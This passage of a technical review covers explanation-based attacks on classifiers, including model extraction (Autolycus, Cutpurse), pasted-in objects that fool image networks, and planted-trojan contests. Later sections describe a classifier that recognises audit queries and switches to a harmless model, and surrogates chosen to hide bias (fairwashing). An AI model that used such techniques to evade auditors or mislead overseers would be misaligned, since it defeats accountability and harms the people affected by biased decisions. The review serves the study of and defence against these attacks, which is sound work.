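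LIME's explanations also show where it divides numerical features into ranges. By default, it creates four ranges per feature, each containing a quarter of the data. If the dividing lines for age are 25, 40 and 60, for example, LIME describes a person of 30 as between 25 and 40. Autolycus uses these dividing lines to choose new values to query, which raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average and by 40.9 points for a logistic regression trained on crop data.

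But the edges describe the data, not the model, so an attacker with similar data can work them out. In the 12 combinations where the edges had clearly helped, the service's edges were no better on average than edges computed from the attacker's data. For some models, one example per class was enough. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.41 points, only when the attacker's examples covered fewer than half of the classes.

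Magara and colleagues then built Cutpurse, an attack that uses no explanations from the service. It computes its own edges, spreads its queries more widely, and searches between inputs of different classes for the point where the prediction changes. The table shows the average fidelity of the copies over all 30 combinations.

| Attack | Explanations from the service | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | None | 68.8% |
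| Autolycus without edges | Ranking | 69.6% |
| Autolycus | Ranking and edges | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | None | 76.8% |
| Cutpurse | None | 80.1% |

Cutpurse did 6.93 points better than Autolycus on data with numerical features, but 2.5 points worse on data with only categorical features, where dividing lines mean little. In the experiments, the attacker also had class probabilities, a few realistic inputs and knowledge of the type of model. The experiments included no neural networks or text, so the results don't directly apply to a filter like Proofpoint's.

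These results concern copying a model, not fooling it. A ranking that is useless for choosing queries may still help an attacker decide which word to add to an email. When Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind's digit network, they found that fooling the target doesn't always require a faithful copy.

Withholding explanations therefore gives a company only limited protection. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attacker can train a copy on predictions alone and explain the copy, as Pearce and Landers did. Hiding the scores as well would make this harder but might not prevent it, since the MetaMind substitute learned only from labels.

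## ImageNet classifiers and pasted-in objects

In an email filter or a malware detector, each feature means the same thing in every input, but in large photographs the same pixel position may show a dog's ear in one picture and grass in the next. This was a minor problem with MNIST because every digit is centred and about the same size.

Guo and colleagues could not fit a class-level surrogate on ImageNet because the images had too many correlated pixels. Even with enough data and computing power to fit one, a pixel would have no fixed meaning. Suppose a network responds to stripes, and consider two neighbouring pixels that are each dark (0) or bright (1). The network's score is 4 if they differ and 0 if they match. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear model gives both pixels a weight of zero and always predicts 2. A mixture of two regressions could fit this pair,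 but stripes in photographs vary in width and angle and can appear anywhere. A surrogate with a single feature for "stripes" would need only one weight for them.

Image networks compute features of this kind internally. A convolutional network runs the same neurons on every patch of an image, so a neuron that responds to fur can detect it anywhere in the image. Researchers have used these neurons to describe classifiers in terms of concepts such as fur, water or wheels.

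These descriptions come from the target's own activations and weights, so they are not surrogates in the strict sense, and making one requires access to the network's internals. But the steps from description to crafted input are the same as with a surrogate.

### How a baseball turns a whale into a shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a global map of InceptionV1, a network that won the ImageNet classification contest in 2014. They built the map, which they call an activation atlas, in four steps:

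1. Run a million training images through the network and record how strongly each neuron in a layer responds at one random position per image. This gives a million lists of several hundred numbers.
2. Arrange the lists on a flat map so that similar ones are close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each cell, generate an image that would produce roughly the average response. This image serves as the cell's icon.

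They also estimate how much each list of activations $h$ supports a class $c$:

$$h \cdot \nabla_h\, \text{logit}_c$$

The method multiplies each neuron's activation by how fast the class score rises with that activation, then adds up the results. To compare two classes, it arranges the icons by how much more they support one class than the other.

In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one icon on the shark side resembled a shark's white teeth and pink mouth, but also the red stitching on a baseball. This suggested that the network used one detector for both, so a baseball might count as evidence for a shark. The researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small ball changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

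One detector could cause both changes. Suppose that "grey whale" starts 2 points ahead of "great white shark" and 10 points ahead of "baseball", and that each unit of the detector's activation adds 1.5 points to "shark" and 3 to "baseball". If a small ball produces an activation of 2, "shark" gains 3 points and passes "whale", while "baseball" is still 4 points behind "whale". At an activation of 6, "shark" leads "whale" by 7 points, but "baseball" leads it by 8 and so ranks first of the three.

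Only the change to "shark" is clearly a failure. A person sees a whale with a baseball pasted onto the picture, so "shark" is wrong, but "baseball" correctly names one of the two objects.

Pasted-in objects had a similar effect on two other pairs of classes. Adding a steam locomotive to a picture of a snorkel made the network more likely to classify it as "scuba diver", apparently because the network used its locomotive detector to recognise air tanks. Adding noodles to a picture of a frying pan made "wok" more likely, though the effect was weaker. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training data had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, more photographs of noodles in frying pans might fix the problem, but the baseball problem comes from a visual resemblance and has no such obvious remedy.

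They then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one for about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 with the best corner and size chosen for each image. They compared the patches with random noise to check that they weren't just covering up the original object. Pictures of unrelated objects would have been a better control, because they would have shown whether any recognisable object has the same effect.

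The researchers used the atlas to choose these objects before testing them, so the choices count as predictions. But they had also built the atlas, and they don't report how many of their ideas failed, though they note that some comparisons reveal no such patches and some icons have no effect. The figure of 2 in 5 is therefore the success rate across images for ideas that worked, and doesn't measure what share of ideas worked.

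### Logical descriptions of neurons

An icon can be ambiguous, and two people may see different things in it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons in words instead. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. For each neuron, a program searches for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that covers the same parts of the images as the neuron's strongest responses. It scores a description by the overlap:

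$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

One neuron that contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole" had the description "(water or river) and not blue". When Mu and Andreas made the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the label changed to "grotto". The same change fooled several other networks trained on the same photographs, which suggests that the data caused the weakness. Another neuron contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label from "corridor" to "clean room", but only in the network they had studied.

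They did the same for a text classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron responded to the word "nobody" and pushed the prediction towards contradiction. Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal in a kitchen, the classifier correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the classifier wrongly predicted a contradiction.

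The descriptions fit the neurons only loosely. With up to ten concepts per description, the average overlap score for the scene network was 0.099. If a neuron and its description cover areas of equal size, that score means about 18% of each area is shared. In a sample of 128 neurons, the researchers judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Loose descriptions can still help find an input that fools the classifier, but they would probably also lead to many that don't. Mu and Andreas present hand-picked examples and no success rate, so we can't tell how many.

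### An automated search for objects to paste

*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, a method that searches without a person's help. It starts with synthetic patches optimised to make a network assign images of one class to another. Like the universal perturbations, these patches work across many images, but people often find them hard to describe. SNAFUE therefore looks for natural pictures that produce similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer.

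The method compares the synthetic patches with 265,457 natural images and picks the 300 most similar. It leaves out any image for which the intended label is already among the network's top ten predictions. Then it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the intended label.

SNAFUE found working patches for all nine successful ImageNet copy-paste attacks that the researchers knew of from earlier work. They then ran it on a ResNet-18 network for every ImageNet class, pairing each class with the five others the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 patches it kept, 3,451 (6.9%) worked in at least half of the photographs. For comparison, the researchers tested pieces cut from pictures of the intended class, and 10.4% of those met the same threshold. These pieces show part of the intended class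 itself, so it's not surprising that they worked better. Random natural images, screened in the same way, would be a better baseline, but the researchers don't report one.

SNAFUE selected its patches after testing them. It tested 300 candidates for each of 5,000 pairs of classes, or 1.5 million patches in total. If none of the discarded patches would have worked in half of the photographs, 0.23% of the patches tested succeeded. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because some pairs may have had more than ten good patches. The validation set has only 50 images per class, so the researchers seem to have measured success on the same photographs they used to choose the patches. The 6.9% may therefore be too high for new photographs.

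The attacks rarely worked between very different classes. The researchers tried to make the network mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as traffic lights and fire engines. Only one of the 1,000 patches worked in at least half of the photographs, although 54% worked in at least one photograph.

In the last step, a person looks at the ten patches for a pair and describes what they have in common. For example, cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, and red or orange cars made it predict fiddler crabs. Some sets had no clear theme. In others, the patches looked too much like the target class, as when pictures of African elephants made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants. Casper and colleagues also captioned the patches with software, which recognised the cats but found no common theme in a set of striped objects.

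### Misleading pictures made from neuron descriptions

One can also generate whole pictures instead of pasting in objects. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) does this for CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. CLIP classifies a photograph by picking the class whose name, in a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", best matches the image.

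The researchers traced how each neuron affects CLIP's output through the later layers. They found that a neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that this effect points in nearly the same direction each time. They wrote that direction as a weighted sum of words, which gives a readable description of the neuron. One neuron's words included both "yacht" and "cabriolet", so that neuron is associated with both boats and cars.

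To make CLIP mistake one class for another, they score every word $j$ in a list of 30,000:

$$w_j = \sum_{n} \gamma_{j,n}\,\langle v, r_n\rangle$$

Here $r_n$ is the direction of neuron $n$'s effect, $\gamma_{j,n}$ is the weight of word $j$ in that neuron's description, and $v$ is the direction the output must move to change the label. A word scores highly if it describes neurons that push the output towards the wrong class. A language model then writes captions that combine the true class with the top-scoring words, and an image generator turns the captions into pictures. The table shows how many of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, averaged over three runs.

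| True class and false label | Random neurons | Words similar to the direction $v$ | Neuron descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse as automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog as deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird as frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship as truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship as automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

The formula determines the words before CLIP processes any of the pictures, so this is much closer to a real prediction than SNAFUE's selection. On average, about one picture in ten worked, compared with one in 170 for random neurons. The advantage over similar words is clear for dogs but not for birds, where the results varied a lot between runs.

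The test was also easier than ImageNet in one respect, because CLIP had only two labels to choose from. Gandelsman and colleagues removed by hand any pictures that showed the wrong class or lacked the right one. This is necessary for a fair test, but it relies on their judgement. They report results for five of the 90 possible pairs of classes and don't explain how they chose them. They suggest that a defender could retrain the model on the misleading pictures, but they didn't try it.

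### Testing explanations with planted flaws

All these studies count the failures that an explanation revealed, but they cannot count the ones it missed because nobody has a complete list of a network's weaknesses. Planting the weaknesses first solves this problem. *What Do You See?* (2020) applied the idea to seven explanation methods and 36 ImageNet models.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether explanations help people find such flaws. They retrained an ImageNet network on data with some wrong labels, so that it learned 12 trojans, which are hidden links between a trigger and a wrong class. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face, and four were visual styles, such as an elephant-skin texture. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, a photograph containing a fork might be labelled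 "cicada".

They then used nine tools that generate or search for images to reveal what makes a classifier predict a class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, they recognised it only about 42% of the time. Showing them images from all nine tools worked best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool reliably revealed the styles.

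The researchers separately tested 16 local explanation methods on images that already contained a pasted trigger. The methods only had to highlight the trigger, but most did little or no better than a simple edge detector. A local explanation can therefore miss the cause of an error even when that cause is visible in the image.

These results support judging an explanation by the failures it reveals, as long as researchers choose those failures beforehand. A striking example such as the baseball shows that a tool can work once, but testing it on planted flaws also shows when it fails. Still, a low score doesn't prove a tool is useless, since the test covers only 12 flaws and depends on how people interpret the images.

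The test is easier than real debugging in some ways. Casper and colleagues (2023) note that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly. People also choose from eight options, so they know what to look for. The test doesn't measure how often a tool makes people suspect a flaw that isn't there, which was a common problem in Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models.

A follow-up removed the multiple-choice options. The network contained four more trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes how five teams tried to name the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

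| Entry | Triggers named correctly |
|---|---|
| TextCAVs | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | 4 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | 3 of 4 |
| SNAFUE | 1 of 4 |

This is the strongest evidence that concept-level explanations can predict failures, because the teams had to commit to their answers before learning the correct ones. The triggers were also fairly weak, each working on 17.6% to 40.0% of images.

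But both entries that named all four compared the flawed network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranks concepts by how much more the flawed network responds to them than an ordinary ImageNet network does. This comparison works well when someone has tampered with a standard model, but it would be much less useful for a weakness that both networks learned from the same data, as may have happened with the noodles and the wok. Researchers have since extended planted-flaw contests to other kinds of data, such as the time series in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026).

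### Predicting failures with sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, so many recent studies use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope each feature will match one concept.

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used such features to predict whether CLIP would misclassify an image. They trained a second network to recognise errors from the 300 most active of 49,152 features. On ImageNet, the predictor's AUROC was 81.4%. This is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 50%. The best earlier method reached 77.6%, and the same approach without the autoencoder reached 64.6%.

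The features clearly help, but this is a different kind of prediction from proposing a baseball, because the predictor needs the image first and learned from labelled errors. Its test images also had the same kinds of corruption and attack as its training images, so the results don't show whether it would catch a new kind of pasted object. Many of the features weren't easy to interpret. When the researchers examined the 2,458 with the highest average activations, only 25.5% matched a consistent class of object.

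The predictor can also help correct CLIP's errors. Ma and colleagues slide a mask over an image that the predictor has flagged as attacked. If covering one area makes the predictor much more confident that CLIP is right, they keep that area covered and classify the image again. This corrected 81.2% of the errors caused by adversarial patches on ImageNet.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, come closer to a global list of weaknesses. They use a related method to estimate how strongly each internal concept influences others in the network, then look for concepts that strongly influence a class but seldom appear with it in photographs. The search flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". Earlier work had already found both problems, so these examples don't predict new failures. They report no direct test of the method, such as pasting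 a bird feeder into a photograph of an empty garden.

A repair was tested on photographs of birds, using a classifier that had learned to associate water birds with water. Suppressing the concepts tied to the background raised its accuracy on water birds shown on land from 48% to 71%. Accuracy on land birds fell from 98% to 95%.

Other studies point to similar inputs but don't create them. *BlueGlass* (2025) found that a feature for hands in an object detector was linked to predictions of knives and phones, even when neither was present. A picture of an empty hand would test whether this link can fool the detector. An AI agent could run many such tests by itself. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent that can generate pictures, edit them and check how a vision model responds.

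A feature that points to the right part of an image may not control the prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), blurring the areas that the features marked weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random areas did, but suppressing the features inside the network didn't change its final predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike their training data, such as an image of a whale with a baseball pasted in.

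### Pasted-in words

For CLIP, the pasted object can be a written word. CLIP learned from images and their captions, and text in a picture can override what the picture shows. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces this to a group of attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between areas of an image. Switching off these heads improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on ImageNet pictures with misleading text and lowered it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

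The repair needs no retraining, but it makes the model worse at reading, which the ordinary ImageNet test barely measures. So it suits a skin-lesion classifier better than a system that has to read road signs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a more selective form, which suppresses a head only when it is more active than is normal for clean images. The repair worked on five versions of CLIP, and the selective form barely reduced accuracy on clean images.

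## Exact, approximate and deceptive explanations

An explanation of an image network can suggest what to paste into a picture, but the edited picture must be tested to see whether the network fails. For a classifier simple enough to treat as a logical formula, an explanation can guarantee the result in advance. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved that such explanations and the inputs that defeat them determine each other.

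### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Suppose an email filter looks at three features. Feature $a$ is 1 if the sender is unknown, $b$ is 1 if the message contains a link, and $c$ is 1 if the message has a program attached. The filter blocks the message if "($a$ and $b$) or $c$" is true.

Ignatiev and colleagues define an explanation of a prediction as a minimal set of feature values that forces the classifier to make that prediction, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that removing any one value breaks the guarantee. The filter has two explanations for blocking a message, $\{a=1, b=1\}$ and $\{c=1\}$. A counterexample is a minimal set of values that forces a different prediction. The filter also has two counterexamples, $\{a=0, c=0\}$ and $\{b=0, c=0\}$. The table shows which feature has different values in each pair of explanation and counterexample.

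| | $\{a=0, c=0\}$ | $\{b=0, c=0\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a=1, b=1\}$ | $a$ | $b$ |
| $\{c=1\}$ | $c$ | $c$ |

Every explanation must contradict every counterexample in this way, as long as the classifier gives only one answer per input. If an explanation and a counterexample were compatible, a message could match both, and the filter would have to both block it and let it through.

Each list can be derived from the other. Reversing one value from each explanation gives a counterexample. Since $\{c=1\}$ has only one value, every counterexample contains $c=0$, along with either $a=0$ or $b=0$ from $\{a=1, b=1\}$. Applying the same procedure to the counterexamples gives $\{a=1, b=1\}$, $\{c=1\}$ and two sets that aren't minimal because they add an unnecessary value to $c=1$.

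This is more useful to an attacker than a ranking of features, which doesn't show which combinations are sufficient for the filter to block a message. If a message from an unknown sender contains both a link and a program, removing the program isn't enough, because the filter still blocks any message with $\{a=1, b=1\}$. The attacker has to change at least one feature in every explanation that applies, for example by removing the link as well.

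### Finding the explanations

The method requires a solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of values guarantees a prediction. If it doesn't, the solver returns an input with a different prediction. On the email filter, the search could go like this:

1. Start with no values at all. This doesn't guarantee blocking, and the solver returns the message with $a=b=c=0$.
2. Drop values from that message for as long as the rest still guarantee that the filter lets it through. This leaves the counterexample $\{b=0, c=0\}$.
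3. Try a smallest set that contradicts it, such as $\{b=1\}$. This doesn't guarantee blocking either. The solver returns $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$, which shrinks to the counterexample $\{a=0, c=0\}$.
4. Try a smallest set that contradicts both counterexamples, which is $\{c=1\}$. This guarantees blocking, so it is an explanation.
5. Try the only other minimal set that contradicts both, $\{a=1, b=1\}$. This is also an explanation, and the search is over.

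Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on neural networks that tell two MNIST digits apart, such as five and six, using pixels that were either black or white. They let only 20 pixels vary in a picture of a five and seven in a picture of a six. In the five, if any one of the 20 pixels was black, the network always answered "five". The only counterexample made all 20 white, which changed the answer to "six". The six had seven one-pixel explanations, each a white pixel that guaranteed the answer "six", and its only counterexample made all seven pixels black.

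This illustrates the theorem, but it would have been simpler to run the small network on all 1,048,576 combinations of the twenty black-or-white pixels. With all 784 pixels free, there would be about $10^{236}$ combinations. Because the researchers fixed the other 764 pixels, each explanation holds for only one picture.

Exact explanations are much harder to compute for larger models. The solver's checks and finding a smallest contradicting set are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm does either efficiently in every case. The lists of explanations and counterexamples can also be enormous. For example, a filter that blocks a message if both features of any one of 20 pairs are present has 20 explanations for blocking but over a million counterexamples, because either feature can be removed from each pair. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) notes that exact explanations of neural networks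 remain a substantial computational challenge, and that researchers increasingly approximate them with verifiers, programs that prove properties of a network.

An exact explanation can also cover just one prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a separate duality for this case, between features that are enough to keep a prediction and features that can overturn it if they change. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) covers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original. If changing some set of features can overturn the prediction within that distance, an adversarial example exists there.

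An exact method can also prove that an attack is impossible. If a message has all three features, no single change gets it past the filter. A gradient-based attack that finds nothing doesn't prove this, because it may have missed a successful change.

### When a changed prediction is an error

Ignatiev and colleagues define an adversarial example as the nearest input with a different prediction, regardless of the input's true class. The filter always lets through messages without a link or a program. This is usually correct, but not if the message is, say, a fraudulent request for a bank transfer. The formula guarantees the filter's decision, but a person has to judge whether the message is fraudulent.

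The digit experiment has this problem too. The researchers chose the 20 pixels because they expected them to be crucial for telling a five from a six. Filling in the gap at the lower left of a five turns it into a six. If the pixels cover that gap, the network was probably right to change its answer, so the picture isn't adversarial in the sense of causing an error.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that one optimisation problem can produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a different decision:

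$$\arg\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'(f(x'), y_{\text{des}})$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change from $x$ to $x'$, $d'$ measures how far the prediction is from the desired one, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The formula does not refer to the true class, so an applicant who pays off a debt and then gets a loan may have solved this problem without fooling the lender's model.

Image researchers usually get round this by assuming that a small enough change can't alter the true class. In *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at York University, Chowdhury (2021) argues against using one limit on the size of the change for all inputs and proposes one that adapts to the local data. A limit that is even slightly too large can have undesirable effects, because inputs of different classes may lie close together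 in one part of the data and far apart in another.

### What 98% agreement leaves open

A surrogate fitted to a target's outputs is not guaranteed to match the target on a crafted input. Suppose a target has 20 yes-or-no features and a surrogate agrees with it on 98% of 10,000 ordinary inputs. Those inputs are less than 1% of the 1,048,576 possible ones, and the target could do anything on the rest without affecting the 98%. Most crafted inputs come from the rest because they are unlike ordinary data. For example, few digits in ordinary data have 50 blanked pixels. Someone crafting an input also looks for places where the surrogate's prediction changes, which is where two models with slightly different boundaries disagree.

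Chowdhury measured how much a surrogate depends on the inputs used to fit it. The surrogates were decision trees of up to 55 nodes, fitted to the labels that neural networks gave to generated points. The networks had been trained on six public data sets, on subjects such as wine, cars and breast cancer, and on four artificial shapes. Some trees were fitted to points that resembled the original data, others to points spread evenly over each feature's range, and others to an equal mix of the two.

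Trees were most faithful to the classifier on test points from the same source as their training points. Trees fitted near the original data often did badly on evenly spread points, and trees fitted to evenly spread points could lose fidelity on the original data. Trees fitted to a mix of the two often did well on both, though not for every data set. Larger trees were generally more faithful.

On Iris, a small set of flower measurements, the trees fitted near the data and the trees fitted to the mix both agreed with the network on 97.8% of the original test cases. This figure alone gives no basis for choosing between them, although on other data sets the choice mattered a great deal for inputs away from the original data.

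Evenly spread points would help less with images, because an image with evenly spread random pixel values is static and looks nothing like a 3 with a hole in its stroke. A surrogate for finding failures on images like that 3 should learn from the labels the target classifier gives to images with holes, much as LEMNA learns from inputs with blanked features.

Chowdhury also fitted small trees to 100 points around a single input. If the tree had one node, the network gave all the points the same label. A larger tree meant a boundary was close, so a small change to the input might alter the prediction. The demonstration used data with two features. With hundreds of features, 100 random points could easily miss a nearby boundary.

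### Checking a suggestion against the target

The surrogate tool *ReasonX* checks its contrasts against the original model. A contrast is a range of feature values for which the surrogate tree predicts a different class. *ReasonX* draws 10,000 random points from that range, queries the original model on each, and reports how often the model's prediction matches the tree's. If the contrast fixes the value of every feature, one query is enough.

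In one example, the original model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The surrogate tree, three levels deep, agreed with it on 92.1% of held-out cases. The tree implied that a man in the higher class would move to the lower one if his capital gain were smaller and his other features stayed within certain limits. The original model agreed on 99.82% of the points sampled from that range, so the tree was much more reliable there than its overall fidelity suggested, and it must be less reliable than average in other ranges.

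*ReasonX* also found contrasts much closer to the original input than DiCE, an established method, did. The average distance to the nearest contrast was 0.065 for the three-level tree, compared with 0.82 to 1.04 for DiCE. But the tool minimises the distance to the tree's boundary, and a point just across it may not have crossed the model's boundary. The comparison does not include the share of these points that were also contrasts for the original model.

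The check is limited because its random points ignore how features depend on each other, so some may describe people who couldn't exist. Sampling also requires fixed values for features such as occupation.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues against explaining black boxes when the decisions deeply affect people's lives. An explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when.

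Rudin gives an example of a surrogate that may use the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a tool that uses only those two features could produce scores that race helps to predict. Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

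The remedy is to use readable models from the start. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the proposal that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no readable model is about as accurate. This is harder to apply to images. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has large advantages there and that it is less clear what makes a model readable.

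A surrogate that is often wrong can still help find fooling inputs, because a query to the target shows whether each suggested input works. If one suggestion in ten succeeds, finding a success takes ten queries on average, and failed suggestions do little harm. A defendant can't check an explanation this way, but anyone able to run COMPAS could settle part of the dispute over it by changing only a person's recorded race and seeing whether the score changes.

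This reply covers the surrogate's wrong suggestions but not the weaknesses it misses, which nobody will test. Craven and Shavlik's tree for DNA sequences, for example, reproduced fewer than half of its network's errors. A successful query also doesn't show why the target failed, which a developer needs to know to repair it. The reason for the Cylance bypass is still uncertain.

Readable models can be just as easy to fool. The email filter with three features is very easy to read, and anyone who reads it can get past it. But readability also lets its developer find every such weakness without a surrogate, and argue about whether the rule is a good one.

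### A classifier with a hidden second model

A query is only useful if the target treats test inputs the same way as real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered an owner who wants to use a biased classifier and expects a regulator to examine it. The artificial variants that LIME and SHAP send to a classifier usually look different from real data. The owner can therefore combine the biased classifier $f$ with a harmless one, $\psi$:

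$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A detector trained to tell real cases from artificial variants selects whether the biased or the harmless part of the model handles each input. Real people get the biased decisions, but the explanation methods mostly test the model on artificial variants, so they mostly record harmless ones.

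The researchers built classifiers that used only race for ProPublica's data on 6,172 defendants and crime data on 1,994 communities, and only gender for data on 1,000 German loan applicants. The harmless part used one or two made-up features unrelated to race for the first two datasets, and the size of the loan payments relative to income for the third. The table shows how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanations of held-out cases.

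| Data | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | Not tested |

Fooling SHAP made the classifier less biased in practice. The versions built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every held-out case, but those built to fool SHAP did so on only 75% to 91% of cases, presumably because the detector mistook some real cases for artificial ones. The attack fails completely if the detector can't tell real and artificial cases apart.

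A surrogate fitted to real data would expose this trick. On real cases the outputs come from the biased part of the classifier, so if it rejects every woman, a tree with a single split on gender matches it perfectly. DMM-MEN's class-level surrogates are fitted to real data. LEMNA, TREPAN and the trees that Chowdhury fitted to evenly spread points are more vulnerable to the trick because they use artificial inputs.

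A deceptive classifier that switches to a harmless model when an input looks artificial could still distort the final query. A digit with 50 blanked pixels looks artificial, so the output might come from the harmless model, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the surrogate was mistaken. Testing inputs that look real would be safer. With a loan model, the tester could change only the gender in a real application, which might not trigger the detector, or compare real applicants who differ in little besides gender.

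Artificial inputs make a surrogate more faithful away from ordinary data, but a dishonest owner can recognise them. A tester could therefore fit one surrogate to real inputs and another to artificial ones, then compare them. For the classifiers built by Slack and colleagues, the surrogate fitted to real inputs would rely on race or gender, and the other mostly on a harmless feature. Such a difference would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove deception, since an honest owner's network can also behave oddly on unusual inputs.

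### A surrogate chosen to look fair

An owner can also leave the classifier alone and publish a misleading surrogate. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company facing complaints about its model could do this. It fits many short rule lists to the model's real decisions, then shows the complainants one that looks fair. The search minimises

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda\cdot\text{number of rules}$$

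Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions, and a higher $\beta$ gives it more weight relative to fidelity.

One target was a random forest that predicted high incomes, with a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen rule list had a gap of only 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. A separate auditing tool ranked gender second in importance for the forest but last for the rule list. On ProPublica's data, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

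Higher fidelity would not rule out the problem, because a surrogate can hide a large gap between groups by changing a few decisions. Suppose a model accepts 150 of 500 men and 85 of 500 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate that accepts 18 fewer men and 18 more women has a gap of 5.8 points and still agrees with the model on 96.4% of people. Changing 65 decisions removes the gap and leaves 93.5% agreement. With two groups of equal size, a surrogate can hide a gap of $u$ by disagreeing with the model on a fraction $u/2$ of the cases.

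In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues tested whether such surrogates can be detected later. On four data sets, they made surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the target model, with fidelity above 81%, 90%, 92% and 96%. Fidelity was similar for people whose data the company hadn't used to fit the surrogate. One surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network also matched three other models on 93% to 95% of cases. Checking a suspect surrogate's fidelity on new people, or after the company updates its model, would therefore miss most fairwashing.

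Fairwashing works with real data, unlike hiding a second model in the classifier. The misleading surrogate is fitted to real decisions, so it matters who chose it. Testers who fit their own surrogate avoid the company's selection, but they could still get a misleading one by chance, because many surrogates may fit almost equally well. Aïvodji and colleagues cite a study in which readable models closely matched a black box while using very different, innocent-looking features.

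When the question is about group rates, the simplest defence is to ignore the surrogate and count the target's own decisions. In the example, these counts show the 13-point gap without any explanation. Queries can then show whether changing the recorded gender changes individual decisions. Even if it doesn't, the model may still be using features correlated with gender.

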